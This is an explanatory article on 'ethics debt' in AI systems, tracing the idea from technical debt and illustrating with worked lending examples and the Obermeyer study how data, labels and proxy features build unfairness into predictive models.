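# Ethics debt in AI systems: how neglected fairness, transparency and accountability get built in, and what repair takes

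## What ethics debt means

Ethics debt is the future cost and harm that people create when they neglect ethical concerns, knowingly or not, while designing or training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. These concerns are mostly fairness between groups, bias in predictions, transparency about how a system reaches its results, and accountability for those results. A bank that never checks whether its lending model wrongly turns away more women than men may build up ethics debt for years before anyone notices. Some authors use the term "ethical debt" instead. The idea extends technical debt, an older concept from software engineering, and has the same uses and some of the same problems.

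### Technical debt

Programmers have talked about debt since Cunningham (1992) described, in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, how a small team built software for managers of short-term securities. The team grew the product from a working prototype and rewrote its mature parts many times. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development, as long as the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. Otherwise, the time programmers later lose to the unfinished code is interest, and enough interest can bring a whole engineering organisation to a halt. The trouble starts when somebody has to change the code, which, as Cunningham noted, may otherwise work fine and keep the customer quite happy.

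As the term spread, its meaning loosened. In April 2016, researchers, practitioners and tool vendors met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, and agreed on a working definition. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) records it. The definition describes technical debt as design or implementation choices that are "expedient in the short term" but can make later changes "more costly or impossible". Its second sentence limits the damage to "internal system qualities", chiefly how easily engineers can maintain the system and develop it further. People who quote the definition often omit this second sentence, but the limit matters a good deal for ethics debt.

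The seminar kept two terms from finance, principal and interest. The principal is the work the team saved by taking the shortcut, or the work a better solution would take now. The interest is the extra work that builds up in the meantime. Suppose a team pastes the same date-handling code into forty files because writing one shared function would take an afternoon longer. The original principal is that afternoon, and the current principal is the week it would now take to clean up the files. The interest includes making each correction forty times and the extra work on new features that depend on the copies.

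Financial borrowers know that they are borrowing, but the seminar's participants left that part out of the comparison because they had found that teams often take on technical debt unintentionally and are surprised to discover it during maintenance. In *Reframing Technical Debt*, a later Dagstuhl group (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) kept the 2016 definition and specified that interest stops when the team fixes the problem or when circumstances change so that it no longer matters, for instance because nobody works on that part of the code any more. The group also warned against using the term for everything that goes wrong in a project, since a flaw that incurs no interest isn't debt.

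### How a predictive model works

The standard examples of ethics debt concern predictive models, so a short account of how people build and use one will help.

A bank that wants a model to predict which loan applicants will repay starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, the measured facts that the model may use (income, existing debts, years in the current job), and a label, the recorded outcome that it should learn to predict (here, whether the borrower repaid). During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its outputs for past borrowers match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers choose the formula that measures how close the match is, which is called the training objective. They then test the model on records held back from training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy.

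The trained model takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, say 0.74, which the bank reads as an estimated 74 percent chance of repayment. The bank then has to pick a threshold, say 0.70, and approve everyone above it. A false positive is an applicant who is predicted to repay but defaults. A false negative is an applicant who would have repaid but whom the bank turns away. (If the model predicted default instead of repayment, the two names would swap.) Raising the threshold to 0.80 reduces bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid, and lowering it does the reverse. The bank's choice of threshold depends on how much it minds each kind of error, which can't be determined from the data.

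The lending rule is spread across all of the model's parameters, not written as a line of code. Changing it usually means retraining all or part of the model with changed data, labels or objectives.

### The 2021 definition

Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos (2021) give the most explicit definition of ethics debt in their research survey, *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*. They use the term for deficiencies in the ethical aspects of an AI system, such as unfairness, biased predictions, or missing transparency and accountability. They write that this debt arises when people neglect these concerns, "deliberately or inadvertently", during design or training. They also make three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the system may still meet all its technical requirements, that repair may mean restructuring and retraining, and that legal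 consequences may follow.

Casey Fiesler, who teaches and researches technology ethics, gave an example of deliberate neglect in the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023). The New York Times had reported an internal email about generative AI in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". As an example of inadvertent neglect, Fiesler's *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist* (2022) quoted the chief executive of the video-call company Zoom: "The risks, the misuse, we never thought about that." The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Fiesler argued in 2023 that so many cases of biased AI were already public that developers could hardly call the next one unforeseeable. If a team knows about those cases and still doesn't check its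 own model, its neglect is arguably deliberate.

Simple arithmetic shows that a model can meet all its technical requirements and still carry ethics debt. Suppose the bank requires 90 percent accuracy and tests its model on 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The model gets 60 of the first group wrong and 30 of the second, so it passes with 91 percent accuracy. Its error rate is below 7 percent for the majority and 30 percent for the minority, but if no requirement covers this difference, the model has met all of them. Bogner and colleagues acknowledge that ethics debt can also accompany lower accuracy, in which case ordinary testing might expose it.

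Bogner and colleagues' boldest claim is that ethical faults can sit so deep in an AI system that they "usually cannot be resolved with only minor data or software changes". Repair may instead require completely restructuring and retraining the models, or making major changes to the source code. There are technical reasons to expect this, above all entanglement, the dependence of a model's parts on one another. But the researchers give no count or source to support "usually". They are more cautious about the law, saying that whether there are legal consequences depends on which regulations apply.

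*Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* cites three papers, two of which share an author, for its definition of ethics debt. It is a mapping study, which sorts and counts what other papers contain. In June 2020 the researchers searched Google Scholar for titles that combined AI terms with words like "technical debt" or "antipattern", and kept 5 of the 90 results. They then followed citations backwards and forwards for four rounds and found 16 more, for a total of 21 papers. Six of these touched on ethics debt, while 16 dealt with debt in the handling of data, 15 with debt in the design and training of models, and 8 with debt in configuration files. The six papers may not have used the word "debt", since the researchers decided for themselves whether a passage described ethics debt.

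Bogner and colleagues also collected 72 antipatterns, poor solutions that developers repeatedly use. Four of these concern ethics. One is the biased model, built on incomplete or irrelevant data or through a prejudiced process. Another is unmanaged social impact, where nobody measures how the system affects people, even in uses like predictive policing. A third is undefined human accountability, where no document states who is responsible for a decision, so people can blame the machine.

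The study lists 46 remedies, but only five appear in more than one paper: tracking configuration changes, defining clear interfaces between components, removing unneeded features, tidying code, and monitoring models in use. These are sound engineering practices, but none is aimed specifically at ethical faults. The study does not measure how many hours or how much money any repair took. It describes its sample as comparatively small and notes that many of the 21 papers build on a single 2015 paper from Google. So the study is good evidence that engineers and researchers had begun to treat neglected ethics as a kind of debt, but the claim that such debt usually needs deep repair is still an informed judgement.

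### Related terms

Other authors drew the same comparison with different concerns in mind. Petrozzino (2021) raised the question of who bears the consequences in the title of *Who pays for ethical debt in AI?* Fiesler answered in the World Economic Forum article that the people who incur ethical debt rarely do. The definition by Bogner and colleagues doesn't cover this point, perhaps because the question rarely arises with ordinary technical debt. *Foresight for ethical AI* traces the debt to the many published frameworks for ethical AI, which developers find hard to put into practice. Lacking concrete ways to handle ethical consequences, and under pressure to be efficient, developers presume that their tool is ethical and don't address the consequences until harm appears.

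The second sentence of the 2016 definition restricts debt to internal system qualities. Bogner and colleagues adopted the definition but quoted only its first half, which leaves out this restriction. Ethics debt fits the full definition badly. The definition covers the difficulty of changing a biased model, which is an internal quality, but excludes the harm to a person whom the model wrongly refuses, which is external.

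de Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti (2024), in *Software Fairness Debt*, dealt with this openly by rewriting the definition. Fairness debt, in their version, is a collection of design, implementation or managerial choices that bring short-term benefits but can make later changes costly or unfeasible. The liability now covers "both societal and internal system qualities". They also compared it with social debt, an existing term for the damage that poor decisions do to the working relations inside a software team. Because fairness debt reaches people outside the team, they concluded that it is a separate kind of debt and no sub-type of the technical or the social one. Repaying it would take social measures as well as technical ones, for example auditing algorithms, improving how a company collects its data, and training staff to recognise discrimination.

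De Souza Santos and colleagues also relied on a literature review. They manually searched ten years of leading software engineering conferences and journals and found 39 studies on fairness, 22 of them about software testing. From these they identified eight sources of bias, including developers' own prejudices, skewed training data and tests that don't check for unfairness. Fifteen of the 39 studies gave no concrete example of the discrimination they set out to prevent, which suggests that much of this research was done with little contact with the people it was about. They left how to measure fairness debt to future work. Fairness debt is narrower than ethics debt, since a system that treats all groups alike but never explains its decisions has only the latter.

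A larger review uses different categories. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) selected 60 studies from 1,351 search results and sorted the debt they found into 31 types by root cause. They separate ethical debt from what they call algorithm inclination debt. Ethical debt covers failures of governance and oversight, such as ignoring consent or privacy, or releasing a system without assessing its ethical risks. Algorithm inclination debt is bias that developers introduce through their modelling choices. Their example is a loan model that developers train purely for overall accuracy on data with few minority applicants. Nothing in the objective penalises refusing a reliable minority applicant, so the model refuses too many of them. Better oversight of consent forms would not have fixed this, because the fault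 lies in the objective.

The separation is useful to anyone repairing a system, since a missing risk assessment and a badly chosen objective need different work. But it isn't always clear. Tukur and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that shows racial bias because its data lacked diversity. They call this ethical debt, though it looks like data debt under their own scheme. They also list ethical debt under algorithm-related causes, but explain it as a failure of moral oversight.

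The different boundaries make the counts hard to compare. Ethical debt has four sources among the 60 studies, against six of 21 in the earlier mapping study. The lower share does not necessarily mean that interest has waned, because algorithm inclination debt has ten further sources, and most of that debt would count as ethics debt under the 2021 definition. Under that broader definition, the loan model has ethics debt whichever step introduced the bias.

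### Where the comparison with debt breaks down

In ordinary lending, the borrower decides to borrow, receives the money and pays it back. With technical debt, one organisation more or less does all three. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) offers a way to describe how ethics debt differs. It distinguishes between deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. One person can do all three, or only one. In the example of the bank's lending model, the bank's managers and developers decide, the bank benefits, and the reliable applicant whom the model turns away is only exposed. The paper describes people in this position as dependent on the decision-makers and in danger of domination, a term from political theory for being subject to someone else's decisions without a say in them.

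The objection that the people harmed never borrowed anything is correct, and it matters in practice. Messy code slows programmers down every day, which gives them a reason to clean it up, but an unfair model may not affect the team working on it. Fiesler pointed out that outside researchers, not the companies, found the racial bias in widely used face analysis systems and in a medical risk algorithm used for around 200 million Americans. In those cases, the companies lacked the usual pressure to fix the problem until outsiders applied it.

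Harm can also remain after the debt is cleared. *Reframing Technical Debt* treats interest as ending once the team fixes the flaw or the flaw stops mattering. By that rule, a company that switches off a biased model clears its technical debt at once, but the people the model has already harmed are no better off. Tukur and colleagues describe a diagnostic model that misses rare but serious illnesses because its developers judge it only by overall accuracy. Retraining the model would help future patients. It may be possible to compensate patients whose illnesses it missed, but compensation is different from repaying a loan, and no sum is enough for some injuries.

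If the interest on ethics debt means accumulated harm, it also leaves out wrongs that harm nobody. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody, and so wrongs other people without harming them. Similarly, a bank may be correct to refuse an applicant but give no explanation or chance to object. The refusal would add no interest, although most people would say that the bank owes the applicant something.

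Ethics debt has no common unit. Financial debt is measured in money, and engineers can at least estimate technical debt in working hours. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite research that puts the interest on technical debt at 25 percent of development effort. But a wrongly refused loan, a missed diagnosis and an unexplained decision don't add up to a total, and even fairness alone has several competing formulas. Technical debt has part of the same problem, which weakens this objection to the concept of ethics debt. Avgeriou and colleagues advised in 2025 against any single metric for technical debt, and they consider comparisons between projects difficult, if not impossible. Engineers still find the concept useful without one number. They can roughly judge whether a repair is worth its cost, since they bear both that cost and the cost of leaving the problem in place. With ethics debt, a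 large part of the interest falls on people outside the company and never appears in its books.

That last point also affects whether taking on debt is sensible. Cunningham thought a little debt was fine, and the 2025 manifesto lists respectable reasons to take some on, such as meeting a contractual deadline or reaching the market early. A company that applies the same reasoning to ethics debt is weighing its own gain against other people's losses, and may sincerely conclude that the debt was worth taking on.

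### What engineers can do with it

For all that, the metaphor has a practical use that talk of values and principles mostly lacks: software teams already have routines for debt. They keep lists of it, estimate it and argue with managers about when to pay it down. *Reframing Technical Debt* recommends recording, for each item, what the team gained from the shortcut, what it would cost to undo, and what it costs to leave in place, together with the cause and a plan for fixing it. An entry for the lending model might read like this:

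- **Shortcut:** released without comparing error rates between groups.
- **Gained:** launch three weeks earlier.
- **Cost to undo:** obtain data on group membership, repeat the tests, and retrain if the gap is large.
- **Cost of waiting:** an unknown number of reliable applicants refused each month; complaints; possible legal claims.
- **Plan:** a named person runs the comparison before the next release.

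The fourth line has to be vague. For ordinary technical debt, the manifesto advises developers to deal with problems they can see even when no metric supports them, and there is no obvious reason to be stricter about ethics debt. The next manager can still learn from an entry with an unknown in it that somebody skipped the check, and when. The group behind the manifesto also stressed that people must be able to report debt without fear for their careers, which probably matters even more when the entry suggests that a product may be discriminating against its customers.

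A list like this works best for deliberate neglect, where someone knows what the team left out. Inadvertent ethics debt can't be listed until someone notices it, which depends heavily on how the team runs the project from its first weeks.

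## How ethical questions get left out of AI projects

A team can leave an ethical question out of a project through deliberate deferral or inadvertent neglect. In deliberate deferral, somebody knows about an issue and postpones it, usually to meet a deadline or save money. In inadvertent neglect, nobody raises the question. If the developers of the bank's lending model know they should compare error rates between groups but release it without doing so, they have deferred the check. It would be neglect if the comparison had never occurred to them.

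Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, found both kinds when they interviewed 14 people who design, study or oversee AI tools against human trafficking. One researcher shared synthetic data about victims, artificial records that imitate the real ones. The researcher accepted that someone might one day trace these back to real people, and planned to deal with that if it happened. Another participant, who worked on investigations, had almost nothing to say when the interviewers asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that people whose job is to find hidden crimes notice the cases they miss much more readily than the people they wrongly suspect, and they don't read the participant's response as a refusal to answer.

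Some concerns fit neither description. A developer in the same study argued that ethics is the responsibility of whoever applies a tool, because its creator can't know how others will use it. This developer had recognized the ethical question but left it to the user. If the user doesn't address it either, the effect on the product is the same as if nobody had considered it.

### The prototype that becomes the product

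*This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) is one of three papers that Bogner and colleagues cite for their definition of ethics debt. It is a small Finnish study that draws on interviews with eight developers and managers from three healthcare projects. The projects were building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, a speech-recognition tool to support diagnosis, and a language-based tool to help people find their way inside buildings. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected more ethical consideration there than elsewhere, given the tradition of medical ethics and Finland's strict rules on patient data. All three teams worked much like start-ups, with little time or money. They were building prototypes to prove that an idea worked, and were already testing them with real customers.

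The researchers compared the concerns each person voiced with what that person had done about them, and treated a concern without action as a sign of weak commitment. They found many such concerns. None of the teams had discussed how its system might affect the people it was meant for. The developers could name several possible harms, but seemed to think of them only because the interviewers asked. Several said that the system was just a prototype. A data analyst on the marginalisation tool admitted that it could skew regional funding or prompt a school to take useless action, then added that "no one is going to die because of it". The developers of a tool that could influence diagnoses of memory illness thought it enough to stress that the software only advises doctors, although people could take its test unsupervised.

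The teams did some useful things without thinking of them as ethics. They documented their code, tracked who changed what, and took errors seriously, because good software work requires it. The marginalisation team also had in-house mathematicians, who helped it understand its own algorithms in depth. It wanted this understanding for business reasons. The other two teams built on outside components that they only partly understood. Their managers set aside no resources for transparency because it wasn't a formal requirement. None of the three had a plan for unexpected behaviour after release.

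Vakkuri and colleagues object to the prototype excuse because prototypes shape the products that follow them. Some of the choices with the largest ethical consequences, such as how the system will learn, come early and can be hard to undo. Cunningham's team also grew its product from a prototype, but rewrote the mature parts many times. Throwing a prototype away leaves little debt, but any flaws in its training data and model carry over if the team reuses them.

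The study only weakly supports a general claim. It covers three projects in one country, five of the eight interviewees were juniors, and the researchers didn't follow the prototypes into use to see whether any became an unfair product. Its findings do, however, agree with a slightly older set of interviews by Vakkuri's group, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). Every respondent in those interviews called ethics useful for their organisation, but none said their development practices took it into account.

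### What has changed since

The picture from 2020 is partly out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, all published by August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. When anyone tested for fairness, it was usually because of a public incident or one persistent employee.

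Studies published since 2023 describe established testing procedures, specialised jobs, and free software toolkits that teams adapt to their own products. Some teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what a model should predict. At some companies, the quality of documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Most of the evidence for growing awareness of AI ethics is weak because it compares different groups of people at different times. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

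Resources have not kept up with awareness. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and a similar number find that even the people assigned to the work lack training for it. If awareness has grown faster than time and staff, more of today's ethics debt is probably deliberate. This conclusion follows fairly naturally from Deng and colleagues' two main findings, though they don't draw it themselves.

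The reviewed studies rely largely on what people told researchers. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI may well care about it more than their colleagues do. Most of the participants were Western, and just nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives two very different figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another. Few of the studies looked specifically at generative AI. So the review is a good guide to which obstacles keep coming up, but it can't show how much unfairness each one causes or whether products have become fairer.

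### Requirements and release dates

Developers build what the requirements specify. The bank in the earlier example required 90 percent accuracy and got it, but the system also had a large gap between groups, which no requirement covered. Adding fairness to the requirements often isn't enough. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on discrimination or privacy already apply, Deng and colleagues found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the expertise to do it.

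Release dates do similar damage. The product team normally sets the timetable and budget, and the people who check for bias have to work within what is left. Practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that short deadlines had kept their evaluations superficial. Managers resist requests for more time, particularly if the work would cost money or delay a launch. For the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) heard much the same from nine practitioners who design, develop or govern AI systems. They described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection, and good intentions that faded during rapid development cycles. Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts match what the larger review found.

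Pressure also comes from outside the company. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI start-ups, reports that the outsiders a start-up depends on for money tend to treat accuracy figures as a sign of quality, without asking what the figures mean in context. A founder who has to show them one number has a strong reason to improve it but little reason to check how errors differ between groups. A participant in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study who worked on corporate software said that most companies don't care about worker exploitation in their supply chains until investors press them, and that "we still need to drive revenue first".

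The same pressures can work in favour of ethics. Deng and colleagues describe teams that got support for making their models explainable once customers asked for it, and employees who won over their managers by pointing to the risk of breaking the law. Some companies hired staff and wrote policies just because they expected a law. But a company persuaded by its own interests may do only as much as those interests require, and practitioners in several studies worried that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

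### What ethics costs a start-up

For a new company, ethical questions compete with everything else it needs to do to survive. A founder of a wearables company told Ustek-Spilda, in *Do-ers v. Postpon-ers*, that "ethics never makes it into my ever-growing to-do list". She made internet-connected devices rather than AI systems, but AI start-ups face the same pressure and also have a problem with data.

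The main figures come from *Ethical AI Development*, for which Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 AI start-ups worldwide between January and March 2021 and received 225 usable responses. The firms were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, though almost half had fewer than eleven. Of those that answered, 58 percent had a set of ethical AI principles. Many of these had never made a sacrifice for their principles, such as dropping training data, turning down a sale or dismissing an employee.

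A start-up that drops data containing personal information may get a less accurate model, and one that replaces a programmer may release its product late, when its survival can depend on reaching the market quickly. Impink (2024) added in the slides *AI Startups and Ethics* that start-ups lack the legal teams, funding and customer data of larger firms, and have no spare resources to absorb such losses.

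Start-ups were more likely to take costly steps if they shared data with large technology firms or had already dealt with the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bessen and colleagues suggest that large firms may pass their own norms on to their partners. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the conference version of the study, also reports that start-ups with ethics policies were more likely to seek expert advice, look for more diverse training data and pay for training on unconscious bias.

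These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that a policy made anyone behave differently. Firms that already cared about ethics may have been more likely to write one. The 58 percent figure may also be too high, because the response rate was 6 percent and founders with nothing to report may have ignored the invitation. The researchers corrected statistically for differences they could observe, such as the age and size of firms, but they acknowledge that this can't remove the effect of unobserved differences.

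### Training and authority

Teams leave out some ethical questions because nobody on the team has learned to ask them. In a survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers from twenty countries, reported in *AI Ethics* (2022), a lack of ethical knowledge was among the most common obstacles, along with missing laws and monitoring bodies.

Poor staff training can also spoil the checks a team does carry out. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which developers tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can still use other features that reveal it. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to argue that the model was fair. A badly done check is arguably worse than a skipped one, because anyone who later reads the project's records will see that somebody tested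 for bias and will have less reason to test again.

Specialists can fill the gap in knowledge, but they often have little power. Across the studies in the review, responsible AI teams were badly understaffed, and their designers and policy experts had insecure positions. Some companies have considered review boards modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Such boards are still rare, and many lack clear authority or a real place in the development process. If a specialist can report a problem but can't delay the release, the company may knowingly ship the product with the problem unfixed, and the people affected are no better off than if nobody had noticed.

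People outside large companies run into a similar problem. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and concluded that doing this responsibly would mean spending time with the people the tool was for. The fellowship that funded the work provided no resources, connections or mandate for this. The developer lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished.

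Practitioners seem to think authority matters. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a review of roughly 150 academic and industry sources with a survey, and ranked twenty things that might encourage ethical development. Bodies that hold people accountable and a leader in charge of ethics oversight came near the top, alongside diverse teams and firm rules on data. The ranking reflects opinions and doesn't measure whether companies with such leaders release fewer faulty systems.

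### When it makes sense to wait

There is a reasonable case for postponing some of this work, because early products often fail and auditing a prototype that nobody ever uses helps no one. Suppose a company builds five prototypes but releases only one, and a proper fairness check takes three days. Checking all five takes fifteen days, while checking only the one chosen for release takes three. Waiting saves twelve days of checking, so it saves time overall if finding a fault late adds less than twelve days to the repair.

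Some problems also can't be found in advance, so the developer who said that a creator never knows how others will use a tool was partly right. Mollen points out in *Prototype Ethics* that developers have to expose a technology to complex real-world environments to evaluate it. A bank can compare error rates on old records, but it can't fully predict how its loan officers will treat the scores, or who will start applying once people hear that a computer makes the decisions.

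However, the calculation with the five prototypes includes only the company's time, not any harm the system does to people before the check. If real customers try out a prototype, that harm can happen well before release.

Developers can also identify many concerns without evidence from use. One organisation in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed from the start that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no account, collected no internet addresses, made sessions reset after two hours of inactivity and added a button for leaving quickly. If they had waited to learn of this risk from use, somebody could have been hurt. Another team, building a tool for workers, considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers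 decided that the photographs put workers at too much risk and left them out.

Postponing ethical questions is easiest to defend while a prototype affects nobody outside the team, provided the team writes down what it has postponed and what event will end the wait, such as the first test with a real customer. The Finnish healthcare projects were already late by that standard, because their customers were testing the prototypes before anyone had discussed how the systems might affect their users.

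## How data, labels and objectives build bias into a model

A team that leaves an ethical question open still has to choose records, a label, features and a training objective, and the model learns from those choices. Bias can enter with each one, and again when the finished model's decisions become training data for the next model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes nine sources of bias in this process. Software researchers mostly look for causes inside the project. Of the 39 fairness studies that de Souza Santos and colleagues reviewed, 14 attributed bias to design choices, 10 to the training data, 9 to the model itself and only 3 to historical patterns (some gave several causes). Yet historical patterns play a large part in most of the well-known cases.

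### Who is in the data

A bank learns whether somebody repays a loan only if it lends them the money. In *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*, Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021) explain that American lenders have historically turned down Black applicants at a higher rate, so their records contain repayment outcomes for relatively few Black borrowers. This is sampling bias, which means that the people in the data differ systematically from the people who will later apply. If nobody checks who is missing, the model's estimates for Black applicants rest on a small set of people whom earlier loan officers approved.

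The bank could lend to more people from the under-represented group until its records balance, but Huang and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive for a real lender. It could also upsample, which means copying the group's existing records. This gives the group more weight in training but adds no new kinds of borrower, so if the records include three self-employed women, the copies will describe the same three.

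Lenders commonly use a third method, reject inference. The lender trains a preliminary model on the applicants it accepted, uses it to guess how the rejected applicants would have behaved, and adds the guesses to the training data. The data now cover everyone who applied, but the guesses repeat any distortion in the accepted applicants' records. Huang and colleagues give the example of predatory pricing, where a lender charges some borrowers so much that more of them default.

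Suppose the bank accepted 400 Black applicants and rejected 600. Because it overcharged those it accepted, 12 percent of them defaulted, compared with the 8 percent who would have at a normal price. A preliminary model that doesn't include the price attributes the extra defaults to the borrowers' own traits and predicts a 12 percent default rate for the rejected applicants too. The final model then learns the inflated rate from 1,000 records instead of 400, which makes the evidence look stronger even though the bank has learned nothing about the people it rejected.

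Developers must also choose how to handle missing entries. Deleting incomplete records is simple, but it removes more people from whichever group has more gaps. Filling each gap with the overall average keeps everyone in the dataset, but pulls a minority's figures towards those of the majority.

### What the label measures

Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool that rated applicants for technical jobs from one to five. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Amazon trained the tool on ten years of its own hiring records. The tool showed bias against women, and Amazon later scrapped it. Hiring records describe what recruiters decided, not how well anyone did the job, so a model that perfectly predicts labels based on those decisions will also reproduce the recruiters' prejudices.

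A label can also go wrong even when it records a real outcome. The best-documented case is the medical risk algorithm that Fiesler cited. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. Fiesler's figure of 200 million Americans covers all tools of this kind, and this one is among the largest. Health systems and insurers use the scores to pick patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and for those between the 55th and 97th, the patient's own doctor decided.

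Obermeyer and colleagues had a commercial algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, which outside researchers can rarely see, as well as the patients' later medical records. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, and the developer used spending as a proxy for need.

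The algorithm predicted spending accurately for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5 percent of scores it cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

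Both findings hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was also Black. Whatever the causes, a model that forecasts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, and training it on more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

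To see what this did to enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance. None of the models the researchers trained came close to 46.5 percent, though people often quote that figure as what a better algorithm would achieve.

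They trained three models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total costs, another only avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The results are for the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
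|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. A developer comparing them on overall accuracy might see little reason to choose one over another, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

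Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

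Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix label bias without new statistical techniques. The result is a strong counterexample to the idea that fixing ethical faults requires a complete restructuring, although the model did need retraining. Conditions were favourable, however, because the hospital already had health data for a new label, the manufacturer cooperated, and the researchers worked for free. The 84 percent figure comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data, before any release to hospitals.

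### Which features carry group information

The hospital algorithm was biased even though it excluded race. Some developers in Deng and colleagues' review deleted the sex attribute, but deleting a protected attribute leaves its proxies, the other features that reveal it.

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, repay loans equally often, but a bank's staff have approved 70 percent of applicants from group A and only 50 percent from group B. The bank trains a model on those decisions, leaving out group membership and using postcode as the only feature. Group A makes up 90 percent of one postcode, North, and group B makes up 90 percent of the other, South. Each group's approval rate was the same in both postcodes.

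The model can do no better than learn each postcode's past approval rate:

- **North:** 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68 percent.
- **South:** 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52 percent.

Since 90 percent of group A lives in North and 10 percent in South, the group's average score is 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 52 = 66.4 percent. The same calculation gives 53.6 percent for group B. The model therefore reproduces 12.8 points of the staff's 20-point bias, even though it never received the protected attribute.

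In this example, the share of the bias that remains is (2p − 1)², where p is the majority group's share of each postcode. That share is 0.64 when p is 90 percent, 0.16 (3.2 points) when p is 70 percent, and zero when the postcodes are evenly mixed. A weak proxy alone therefore does limited damage to average scores. But real models use many features, and several weak proxies together can identify a group much better than any one of them.

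Turning scores into decisions can widen the gap between groups. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 60 percent, it approves everyone in North and refuses everyone in South. Then 90 percent of group A and only 10 percent of group B get loans, a gap of 80 points, compared with 20 when staff made the decisions. The members of group A who live in South are refused too.

In this case the bias starts in the label, and the model reproduces it through the postcode. If the bank had repayment records for everyone and trained the model on those, both postcodes would get the same score, because the groups repay equally often.

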